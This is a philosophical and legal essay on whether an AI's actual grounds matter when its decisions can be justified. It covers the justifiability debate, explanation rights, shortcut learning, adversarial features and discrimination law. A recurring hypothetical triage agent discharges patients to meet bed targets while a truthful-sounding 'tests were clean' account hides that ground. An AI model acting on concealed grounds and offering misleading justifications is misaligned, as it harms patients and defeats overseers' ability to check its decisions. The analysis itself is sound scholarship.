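Even an agent that passed every behavioural test in the table would not persuade everyone that it had reasons of its own. Zerilli would have all the evidence the intentional stance requires, and Graff's objection that a black-box model has no recognisable concerns would be much harder to defend. But Keshet could still deny that the agent owned its decisions, and Graff could still deny that it had moral reasons, because it would not be answerable to anyone. Better tests will not settle that part of the dispute, because it depends partly on how people treat the agent.

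## Whether the actual basis matters if the decision can be justified

The hospital might hope to avoid these disputes. Any cardiologist could defend sending home a man with clean tests, whatever the agent based its decision on and whether or not a machine can have reasons of its own. If the hospital needs only that defence, it doesn't have to find out why the agent discharged him.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend roughly the view that a decision's actual basis doesn't matter if the decision can be justified. They argue that people who want a machine's decision explained expect its motivating reasons, which the usual tools can't supply. Those tools fit a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near a single case, and Babic and colleagues regard the result as a rationalisation. They argue that an organisation can still give people normative reasons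 for a decision, and work these out by ordinary moral argument without examining how the machine works. They conclude that we can trust a model without understanding it if it is reliable and justifiable.

### Kidneys, painkillers and red sports cars

Their main case concerns Tom, who needs a kidney and wants to know why an automated system has put him so low in the queue. To justify his place, the people responsible would compare him with the other patients on how badly he needs the organ, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many years of good health it would give him. They might also insist that race play no part, whatever the consequences.

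Now suppose that, of 100 patients, 50 white patients aged 51 to 60 and in poor health have the first 50 places, and 50 Black patients aged 21 to 30 and in good health have the rest. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, and nobody has to inspect the algorithm to see the problem.

They give two more examples to separate trust from understanding. Scientists still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that approve drugs, so trust doesn't require understanding. The other example is a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs. It weighs all the right factors, but it also cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Everyone can understand this algorithm, and understanding it makes them trust it less.

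Babic and colleagues also compare justification to the work of an appeals court. An American appeals court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. It does not ask whether a judge who used to be a prosecutor really sided with the police out of habit.

These examples depend on the actual basis more than the conclusion suggests. The sports car algorithm is wrong because it counts the car. If it were opaque, a reviewer could find a respectable case for nearly everyone's place in the queue and never notice the penalty. Similarly, a ban on using race restricts what goes into a decision, so showing that Tom's place was reasonable isn't enough to confirm that his hospital obeyed the ban.

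Babic and colleagues consider whether the racially divided queue might be defensible if a coin flip had decided each place. It could be, but only if the system really decided that way, and the chance of a random ordering putting all 50 white patients first is about 1 in 10²⁹. They also admit, in a footnote, that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals court even if the bribed judge had written a sound opinion.

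They can reply that a justification may cover the process as well as the results. But such a justification includes a claim about what the system actually did, and somebody has to check that claim. Their view works best for decisions where the merits of each option are clear and no grounds are forbidden.

### Which decisions need explaining

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether an explanation should be demanded depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A parent can reasonably demand that a girl explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. It would be silly to require all children to be "explicable", and Robbins thinks it is equally misguided to require this of all AI.

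Software that flags suspicious card payments, for example, needs no explanation because a customer can confirm a genuine payment and the bank will unlock the card. Software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest also needs none, because it recognises 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and does so 30 seconds sooner on average.

Robbins concludes that opaque machine learning should not make decisions that need an explanation, such as refusing a loan. Making the system explain its decisions would not help, Robbins argues, because people can check an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. If they know that, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program. Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations should count without knowing how much weight to give each one. A law school might decide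 to consider only college grades and admission test scores, but still need machine learning to find the best way to combine them.

Babic and colleagues present their account as a way of doing what Robbins suggests, but Robbins wants more than a justification. Suppose a chess player makes the best possible move because it leaves the board looking balanced. The move is justified, but nobody should take that player's advice about the next one. Robbins concludes that asking whether a decision was justified is not enough, and that a person overseeing an algorithm needs to know which considerations contributed to its result.

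Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (the idea that a state should justify its power in terms all its citizens can accept), and a right to an account of a whole system. They find each unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science.

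Karlan and Kugelberg grant that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare to support a right to an explanation. It is hard to know how rare they are, since by definition nothing else would reveal them. Even if patients have no such right, a hospital may have good reason to find out what its agent is doing.

Kate Vredenburgh defends the right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) because people need to be able to advocate for themselves. They need to know how a system decides so that they can plan around its rules and hold somebody to account for its mistakes. A justification may not be enough for this. If the bank tells Lucie, the mortgage applicant with the score of 550, that people who pay late are more likely to default, it has given a good reason for a low score. But if the system marked her down for following French film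 fans, paying her bills early for a year will not raise her score.

### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised an objection to autonomous weapons that would apply even if the weapons always chose the right targets. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a country populated mainly by that group invades his own, he enlists and kills many enemy soldiers. His side's cause is just and he obeys the rules of war, but he kills out of hatred. Purves and colleagues think there is something wrong with this, and that we should prefer a soldier who fights for the right reasons. They argue that an autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons either, because it cannot act for reasons at all.

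Graff would accept that last step, but others dispute it. The comparison is also imperfect, because having no reasons is different from having vile ones. A missile has no reasons, and we judge its use by the reasons of the commander who fired it. This reply gets weaker as the weapon makes more choices itself, but somebody still decides to deploy it. Our reaction to the racist soldier may also be partly a prediction. We are told that he obeys the rules, but it is hard not to wonder what he would do if left alone with prisoners. Even if the objection succeeds, it might not outweigh the lives that a more accurate weapon would save.

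The objection is related to a wider view about moral worth, the credit an agent deserves for doing the right thing. Unlike Kant, Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits hold that an agent can deserve this credit without acting from duty, as long as the agent acts for the reasons that make the action right. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. He deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he couldn't put it that way. Markovits adds that the agent need not be reliable. A fanatical dog-lover who risks his life for strangers deserves credit, even if he would have abandoned them had his dog needed him.

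On this view, the careful agent might deserve credit for discharging the man with clean tests, if software can deserve credit, and the bed-target agent could not. But moral worth is about the agent, and the discharge may be right whichever agent made it. T. M. Scanlon argued in his 2008 book *Moral Dimensions* that an agent's reasons usually affect what an action means but seldom affect whether it is permissible. Few hospitals want to praise their software, so moral worth alone gives them little reason to investigate the grounds of its decisions.

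### What deciders owe the people they decide about

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that decision-makers sometimes violate these duties by using an automated system. The duties are partly epistemic, concerning what decision-makers find out and believe, and partly practical, concerning how they act on it. A violation counts heavily against using an opaque system.

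This would explain why the bed-target patient still has a complaint even though he recovered. He can fault the hospital for failing to consider him, whether or not the software has reasons.

The hospital might answer that it considered the patient in advance, when it tested the agent on thousands of patients like him and chose the version that kept them safest. That answer is fair if the hospital knows roughly what the agent takes into account. Otherwise, the hospital can't say whether any fact about him made a difference. The duty therefore seems to be more about knowing how the agent generally decides than about reconstructing every discharge decision.

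Babic and colleagues agree that respect matters, and say that giving a morally sensible account to a patient who has been refused care can show him respect. They also say that a narrative is a worse justification if it is misleading. "Your tests were clean" is true and a good reason for discharge, but a patient the agent sent home to meet a bed target will naturally take it as the agent's reason.

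### Whether explanations improve outcomes

Many defenders of opaque systems care mainly about outcomes. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes several versions of this view. Alex London argues that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can leave diseases undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors can trust a system because it is reliable, though they set a high standard for reliability. Software that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not meet that standard even if it scored well on tests, because experts have no reason to think faces indicate criminality. Maya Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination by looking at who gets which results.

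Buijsman replies that even if accuracy is what matters, it should be the accuracy of the person and machine together, since someone usually reads the machine's output and then decides. In one study, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without help, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system. Other people rely on the machine too much. When 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

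It is less clear that explanations solve this problem. In most studies, telling people which features mattered to the model, or what would have changed its answer, has made little or no difference to their performance. Buijsman points out that these explanations didn't help people predict the model's outputs either, so the studies may show only that the explanations were poor. In a few studies, explanations designed to make answers easier to check reduced overreliance. In another, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that later became less accurate. Those who had seen only its answers kept relying on it as much as before, but explanations seemed to make this less likely.

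But an explanation can help somebody check an answer without describing how the machine reached it. A worked solution to a puzzle is useful even if the chatbot found the answer some other way. Babic and colleagues could accept all of these results, since people can also check a good justification.

The actual basis matters more for Buijsman's other argument, about correcting mistakes. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. To fix this, the engineers needed to know that the software was responding to the moon's shape and colour. Even an excellent justification for slowing down at orange lights would not have helped them. Likewise, a person who wants to dispute the reasoning behind a decision has to know what the reasoning was.

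Buijsman concludes that a human should be able to explain the final decision without referring to an opaque system, not that hospitals and companies should avoid such systems. One health insurer uses software to approve the claims that score highest and sends the rest to employees, who decide without AI assistance, so a person can explain every refusal. A system for diagnosing sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests, and doctors make the diagnosis from the test results.

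This arrangement still leaves part of the process unexplained. If the insurer's software sent more claims from one district to the employees, people there would face more scrutiny than people in other districts. The employees could give a sound explanation for every refusal, but they would not know why the software had sent them the claim.

### Predicting the next decision

The predictive argument for caring about grounds is that two agents with different grounds can agree on every case so far and disagree about the next one. The careful agent and the bed-target agent, for example, disagree when a patient has an abnormal test on a crowded evening. This argument doesn't rely on moral worth, respect or rights.

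Suppose such patients make up 1 in 500 of those the hospital sees in summer. A summer trial with 300 patients has a 55% chance of including none of them, in which case the two agents will have identical records and a doctor could justify every decision in them. If the figure rises to 1 in 50 in winter, the next 300 patients will include about six.

Babic and colleagues think we look for a machine's motives, to decide whether to trust it later, because we do this with people. In their view, machines generally have no readily discernible motivations and are "only useful or not useful". But the predictive argument doesn't require motivations. The classifier that took snow as a sign of a wolf had none, and it would still fail on a husky in the snow. The argument requires only that the decision depend on something that can vary independently of what makes the decision right. Babic and colleagues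 themselves require a model to be reliable, and the reliability of such a model in new cases is in doubt.

Testing can sometimes show that an agent's decisions are reliable without revealing their grounds. Suppose the hospital draws 300 patients at random from those the agent will go on to see, and the agent discharges none of them wrongly. An agent that wrongly discharged 1 in 100 would have only about a 5% chance of doing so well, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100. But this holds only for the same mix of patients, so a trial in summer doesn't justify the same confidence about patients in winter.

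The hospital could instead invent charts with abnormal test results on crowded evenings, and the bed-target agent would fail the first one. But an auditor would have to already suspect that beds affect the agent's decisions to think of this test. A chart with just 20 yes-or-no entries has more than a million possible versions, so the auditor can't try them all and needs some idea of the agent's grounds to choose which ones to test.

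Testing can therefore substitute for knowing the grounds of a decision when future cases will resemble the tested ones, the agent will stay the same and cannot tell a test from a real case, and mistakes will come to light before they do much harm. Paracetamol meets these conditions well, because next year's patients will have much the same bodies as last year's and a tablet works the same way inside a trial as outside it. Card fraud software meets them less fully, but its mistakes do little harm. A triage agent that gets a software update in November, just before the winter rush of patients, does not meet them.

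Testing can also reveal things that knowing the grounds would not. Robbins describes software that beats dermatologists at recognising cancerous moles but performs poorly on dark skin. Skin colour is not one of its grounds, so only testing on enough patients with dark skin would show the problem. The ground of one decision also does not always predict the next, as Markovits's dog-lover shows. To predict later decisions, an auditor needs to know what the agent would rely on when its considerations conflict.

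### Two legal rules about the basis actually used

Courts on both sides of the Atlantic have held that a good justification is not always enough to uphold a decision. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed a Securities and Exchange Commission order that stopped a company's managers from profiting from shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The Commission said it was applying principles that courts had already established, but the Supreme Court found that courts had not established them. The Commission's lawyers offered other grounds, based on its experience with reorganisations. The Court refused to uphold the order on those grounds, because a court must judge an agency's decision by the grounds on which the agency acted.

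The Court contrasted this with an appeal from a lower court, where a higher court should uphold a correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason. Congress had given the Commission a choice to make, and judges who supplied a better reason would have been making that choice themselves. Babic and colleagues' comparison with an appeals court may therefore suit a discharge that clean test results alone can settle. A hospital's agent that has to weigh one patient's risk against another's wait for a bed is more like the Commission. A reviewer who thinks of a good reason for its decision afterwards is making a judgement that perhaps nobody made at the time.

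The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result for reasons of its own, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. That outcome shows a limit of the rule, which applies only to the grounds an agency puts on record. Courts normally don't question officials about their actual reasons, so an agency can write a sound record for a decision it made on other grounds. There are exceptions, as in 2019, when the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived.

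A government agency that uses opaque software can truthfully record that it relied on a prediction, yet be unable to explain the basis for that prediction. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting their agency, and that predictions nobody can explain compromise this.

The European case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are fully automated and affect them significantly. On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that this requires an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither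 a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

A *Chenery* violation can undo the agency's decision, while the European ruling gives the customer information and leaves the credit score in place. But the European rule is stricter about how the system actually worked, because a sensible reason that played no part in the score would not satisfy it. An agency can satisfy *Chenery* with a record that hides its real motive, as long as nobody finds evidence of the pretence.

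US law gives no general right to an explanation, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The federal consumer finance regulator had warned lenders that using a complex model did not excuse them from this duty. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains. A Colorado law requiring explanations of consequential decisions will take effect on 1 January 2027.

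Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the data protection rule does not, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision using a machine's output. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. A person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

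The wording of Article 86 leaves room for the kind of answer Babic and colleagues favour. A hospital could tell the patient in the bed-target case that software recommended his discharge and that his tests were clean, then claim to have given him the main elements of the decision. If courts read the article in light of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, the hospital would also have to mention the bed target.

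Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's other duties, but the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. The regulation also postponed, until 2 December 2027, the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk. A hospital might therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. The duties to keep logs start on the same date, so even a hospital that accepts the duty to explain may lack the records to do so.

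## Which grounds count as valid

If the hospital does find out what its agent relied on, it then has to decide whether that ground was acceptable. People who agree that a bed target is a poor reason to send home a sick man may disagree about harder cases. The agent might have relied on a test result that was wrong through no fault of the agent's, on a pattern in an X-ray that no radiologist can see, or on the patient's sex. It might also have had good reasons for each of two choices and no reason to prefer one over the other.

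### True, or reasonable on the evidence

The best-known case comes from Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, and Feldman retells it with a doctor called Jill and a patient called John. Jill has three drugs. Drug A will relieve John's disease without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 80 and death 0, the expected utilities are

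EU(A) = 80

EU(B) = EU(C) = 50% × 100 + 50% × 0 = 50

Jill should obviously give drug A, yet she knows it is not the best drug for John. If what she ought to do depended on all the facts, known or not, she could be certain she was doing wrong by giving it. Philosophers called perspectivists conclude that what people ought to do depends on their perspective, for example on their evidence. On this view, a ground has to be reasonable but need not be true.

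Objectivists, who think all the facts count, have a stronger case when the evidence is misleading. McHugh and Way (2017), in *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought*, borrow an example in which a doctor has every reason to think drug A would save her patient and drug B would be fatal, when the reverse is true. Suppose the doctor asks a pharmacist, who knows that somebody switched the labels, what she ought to do. The natural answer is "Give her B", not "You ought to give her A, but that will change once I tell you about the labels". So the doctor seems to be asking about the facts rather than her evidence. A perspectivist can reply that the doctor wants better evidence before she decides, which the pharmacist is giving her.

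Objectivists can also agree that Jill would be reckless to gamble on B. They can call the cure the best option and drug A the wisest choice. An assessor can use both verdicts. Jill's choice needs no correcting, but John got 80 when he could have had 100, so a test that distinguished B from C would be worth up to 20.

Some utilitarians turned to expected utility because nobody can know all the results of an action in advance, which seemed to make their theory impossible to apply. Feldman argues that this change does not answer the objection, because an agent that can't foresee the results may not know their probabilities either.

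*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) describes a way for an agent to decide without probabilities. The system combines deontic logic, which deals with obligations and prohibitions, with doxastic logic, which deals with beliefs, so that a program can work out which norms apply given what an agent believes. Each norm has a weight, and the agent picks the decision whose broken norms have the lowest total weight.

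In their example, a self-driving car believes that an emergency vehicle is coming up behind it. One norm, with a weight of 1, requires it to move right for emergency vehicles. Another, with a weight of 2, forbids it to move right if a cyclist is on that side. The car has no belief about whether one is there.

| Decision | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist | Worst case, given the car's beliefs |
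|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Optimising on the actual facts means using whichever of the two middle columns matches them, so the car should move if the road is clear and stay if it isn't. Optimising on the car's beliefs means using the last column, so the car should stay in either case. Its decision to stay was sound even if the road was in fact clear and it held up an ambulance unnecessarily.

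The last column uses the worst case because Engesser and Ciabattoni see no justification for averaging over possibilities that may not be equally likely. This rule is very cautious, since it would keep the car in its lane even if the chance of a cyclist were one in a thousand. If the car could estimate that chance, the expected penalty for moving right would be twice the chance, so the car should move whenever the chance was below a half.

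Engesser and Ciabattoni also prove that the two ways of optimising agree under certain conditions, mainly that the norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs and that those beliefs are correct. They rewrite the first norm as "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and you can rule out a cyclist", and the second as "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist". The car that stays put then breaks no norm under either way of optimising.

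This agreement has a drawback: a car with a broken microphone never believes that an ambulance is coming, so it never breaks the rewritten norm, however many ambulances it blocks. It also has no false beliefs, only missing ones. The logic can't express an obligation to hold a particular belief, although a designer could add a separate duty to listen. Any standard that excuses false grounds needs a duty like this, or it will also excuse the triage agent that never opened the file with the heart tracing.

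### Features that predict

A ground can be true and well supported and still be a poor basis for a decision. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that a classifier trained on hospital X-rays can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Suppose that 80 of the 100 collapsed lungs in an archive already have drains. A classifier that detects only drains will find 80 of them, which might look respectable, but it will find none among newly arrived, undiagnosed patients because they don't have drains yet.

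Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines it as relying on cues that are predictive in the training data but not causally related to the task. The definition needs some care with chest drains, because a collapsed lung does lead a doctor to insert one, but only after the doctor has found the collapsed lung. Other shortcuts have even less to do with the disease. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) mentions models that take the cables of a heart monitor as a sign of atelectasis, another lung condition. According to *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 classifiers had learned traces of how each hospital took its images.

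Nobody defends the chest drain as a ground for diagnosis, but it is harder to judge a feature that predicts well on new images and that people can't perceive. Evidence of such features came from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a network that labelled a photograph of a panda a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a change that no person could see. Many researchers assumed that such mistakes came from noise that the networks had memorised.

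Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this assumption as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary network to classify photographs.
2. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, picked another category at random, such as "cat", and altered the pixels imperceptibly until the network classified the picture as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat" and did the same with the rest of the training set. To a person, the result looked like a collection of photographs with the wrong labels.
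4. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, all pictures from a given category had the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from visible features would have lowered its test score. It still got 43.7% right. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about what a photograph shows.

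Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. If a feature f assigns a number to each image x, and the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is non-robust if tiny changes to the images, chosen to do the most damage, can push that average below zero. They point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. (Not every adversarial example exploits such a feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the others "adversarial bugs".)

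Buckner thinks these features could be bad grounds or only unfamiliar ones. Some birds see colours that people can't, so a plumage pattern that looks dull to us may be vivid to a mate, and those colours are a good basis for the bird's choice. On the other hand, flickering sunlight in a German forest reliably gave Buckner a visual migraine while cycling. The jagged shapes of the migraine predicted the forest perfectly but were not part of it. Buckner calls predictive patterns of this kind artifacts. They come partly from the way an observer processes the input, like lens flares in a photograph.

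Buckner suggests telling artifacts from real features by checking whether quite different methods find the same feature and whether acting on it changes anything in the world. Taking migraine medicine, for example, does not change the trees.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) effectively ran the first check in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used several training methods to train networks on either invisible patterns or visible features alone, then measured how much of the accuracy available from normal images each network kept. With ordinary supervised training on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, the invisible patterns preserved 64.5% of that accuracy. With contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same picture, they preserved only 7.4%. The visible features preserved 88.0% and 77.5%, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible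 patterns are shortcuts that suit one way of training. This makes the patterns look like artifacts, but a hospital that uses only supervised training might not care, as long as the patterns keep predicting disease.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained networks only on invisible patterns. These networks identified pneumonia in chest X-rays with 81.6% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers then compared ordinary networks with ones trained to ignore patterns that tiny changes can flip, testing both on normal images and on images with faults such as blur, noise and changed contrast.

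| Images | Network | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Trained to ignore fragile patterns | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Trained to ignore fragile patterns | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Across the five kinds of image studied, ignoring the fragile patterns lowered performance on normal images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It raised performance on degraded images by 8 to 33 points for every kind except the pneumonia X-rays. The degradation was artificial and the images were only 32 pixels wide, so the figures may not carry over to a working hospital. The patterns do not always help even on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test photographs on which networks trained to resist small changes do better than standard ones.

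An invisible feature is a bad ground if it stops predicting when the scanner or the patients change, as many such features seem to do, but not just because it is invisible. People can often foresee this failure when they can see what the feature is, but they have to test for it when they can't. For example, anyone who knows that a classifier relies on chest drains knows without testing that it will fail on untreated patients.

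Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that much of this testing is possible without understanding. Researchers could locate a distinction inside a language model, manipulate it and measure its effects on behaviour, even if no human concept matches it. They argue that such distinctions are possible because a model's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. They leave open whether trained models use any distinctions that people could never describe.

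An auditor who can measure the effects of an invisible feature may still not know what the feature represents. It could be an early sign of disease, or it could reflect the patient's sex, age or race, which *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reports that diagnostic models can use as unintended predictors.

### Accurate but forbidden

Considering a patient's age is often good medical practice. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that models can estimate age from a chest X-ray and that enlarged hearts are more common in older people, so a model that uses age may be more accurate. American employment law, however, forbids some grounds for decisions even when they lead to accurate predictions.

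In the 1970s, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees pay almost 15% more than men into their pension fund, because women live longer on average, which makes their pensions more expensive. In 1978 the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled that the department had broken Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man.

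The law against disparate treatment, which means treating somebody worse because of a protected characteristic, is a rule about grounds. Since 1991, an employee suing under Title VII has only had to show that the characteristic was one motivating factor. An employer that can prove it would have made the same decision anyway may avoid paying damages, but it has still broken the law.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, mentions a version of April's job application in which the software rejects her because of her skin colour, and she is later found to have forged her diploma. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 1995. A Nashville newspaper publisher had dismissed a woman who said the real reason was her age. During the lawsuit, the publisher learned that she had copied confidential papers, for which it would have dismissed her anyway.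 The Court held that she could still sue, because the publisher could not have acted on something it didn't know. The justification found later did not replace the original ground, but it reduced what she could win, and she would not normally get her job back.

The best argument against forbidding accurate grounds is that doing so can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, even though the scores took a defendant's sex into account. Women reoffend less often than men, so a tool that ignored sex would tend to overstate their risk. The court reasoned that the extra accuracy was good for defendants too. The case concerned sentencing rather than employment, but the two courts gave opposite answers to much the same moral question of whether a member of a group can complain about a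 prediction that is correct for the group.

Even when everyone agrees to forbid a ground, deleting it from the data doesn't remove its influence. Suppose managers have been marking down job applicants from one group by 10 points for no good reason. The employer deletes group membership from the files and trains software on the old marks. The files still give each applicant's district. Two districts have equal numbers of applicants, but 80% of applicants in the northern district belong to the group, compared with 20% in the southern district. If the applicants are otherwise alike, the software will learn to take 8 points off northerners and 2 off southerners. Members of the group will then lose 6.8 points on average and everybody else will lose 3.2, so more than a third of the original gap remains. Northerners from outside the group now lose 8 points as well. If the files also contain schools,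 hobbies and first names, the software may be able to restore nearly all of the gap.

This is hard to call disparate treatment, because courts look for an intention to discriminate and nobody here had one after the deletion. US law also recognises disparate impact, which concerns effects and which the Supreme Court established in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passes in two aptitude tests for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company couldn't show that either was related to job performance. In a modern case, the employee first shows that a practice harms a protected group more than others. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it can, the employee wins by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally good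 alternative that would do less harm.

The second step tests relevance, and a shortcut will often fail it. The district in the example predicts only what prejudiced managers would have said. But the test applies only once a practice has had an unequal effect, so an irrelevant ground that hurts every group equally is lawful. Enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases lower priority. An executive order cannot repeal the statute, though, and employees can still bring their own cases.

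An employer that tries to correct an unequal effect may break the rule against disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had done so by throwing out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because hardly any Black candidates had scored high enough. Developers who adjust a model's scores by race to even out its effects could face the same objection.

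People may also have a complaint about grounds other than protected characteristics. *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) discusses IMPACT, a scoring system that the public schools of Washington, DC used to identify ineffective teachers. The schools dismissed roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and the lowest 5% in 2011. Much of a teacher's score came from a "value-added" model, which is meant to isolate the teacher's contribution to pupils' results in annual tests.

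There was a reasonable case for IMPACT, since it left less room for favouritism and pupils might have learned more if the schools had replaced their worst teachers. But poverty also affects test results. Nearly a quarter of pupils came from low-income families in the richest of the city's eight wards, compared with 88% in the poorest, where the system identified fewer high-performing teachers. The American Statistical Association has said that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores, and that value-added scores have large errors even with several years of data.

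Rubel and colleagues argue that the errors alone do not show that the schools wronged anybody, since these might have fallen evenly on all teachers, and dismissing people can be justified even though it harms them. They hold that an action is permissible only if it is allowed by principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. A teacher can endorse losing her job for teaching badly, but hardly for her pupils' hunger or homelessness, which she can't control.

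This objection would still hold even if the predictions were more accurate, because whether a ground is permissible depends on the decision it is for. A system that predicted perfectly which classes would do badly in next year's tests would be an excellent basis for deciding where to send extra help, but still a terrible basis for deciding whom to dismiss.

The law may require less than this. In Tennessee, a physical education teacher and an art teacher sued after the state evaluated them partly on students' test scores in subjects they did not teach. A federal court dismissed their case in 2015 because it found the policy rational enough to be constitutional.

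### When good reasons leave the choice open

Even when all the grounds are good, they sometimes don't settle what to do. Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither need be the better choice, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, and for many people it wouldn't. Raz calls such options incommensurate. Kozlovski prefers the term "reasons underdetermination" and keeps "incommensurability" for one possible source of it, the lack of a common unit for measuring the options.

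Kozlovski argues that this is a problem for meaningful human control, a set of requirements for AI systems that grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. One requirement, tracing, is that at least one person understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it. The other, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. They explain that a self-driving car can respond correctly to every reason to brake or change lanes and still fail to track its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

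According to Kozlovski, tracking requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result. Philosophers have proposed several ways to do this. One counts only normative reasons, but those fail to decide between the law and the clarinet. Another specifies in advance which moral considerations the system should deal with, but those can conflict too. A third gives each reason a value for how closely it bears on the action, with rules for which reasons take priority. This could settle every conflict, but it requires a unit of measurement that may not exist.

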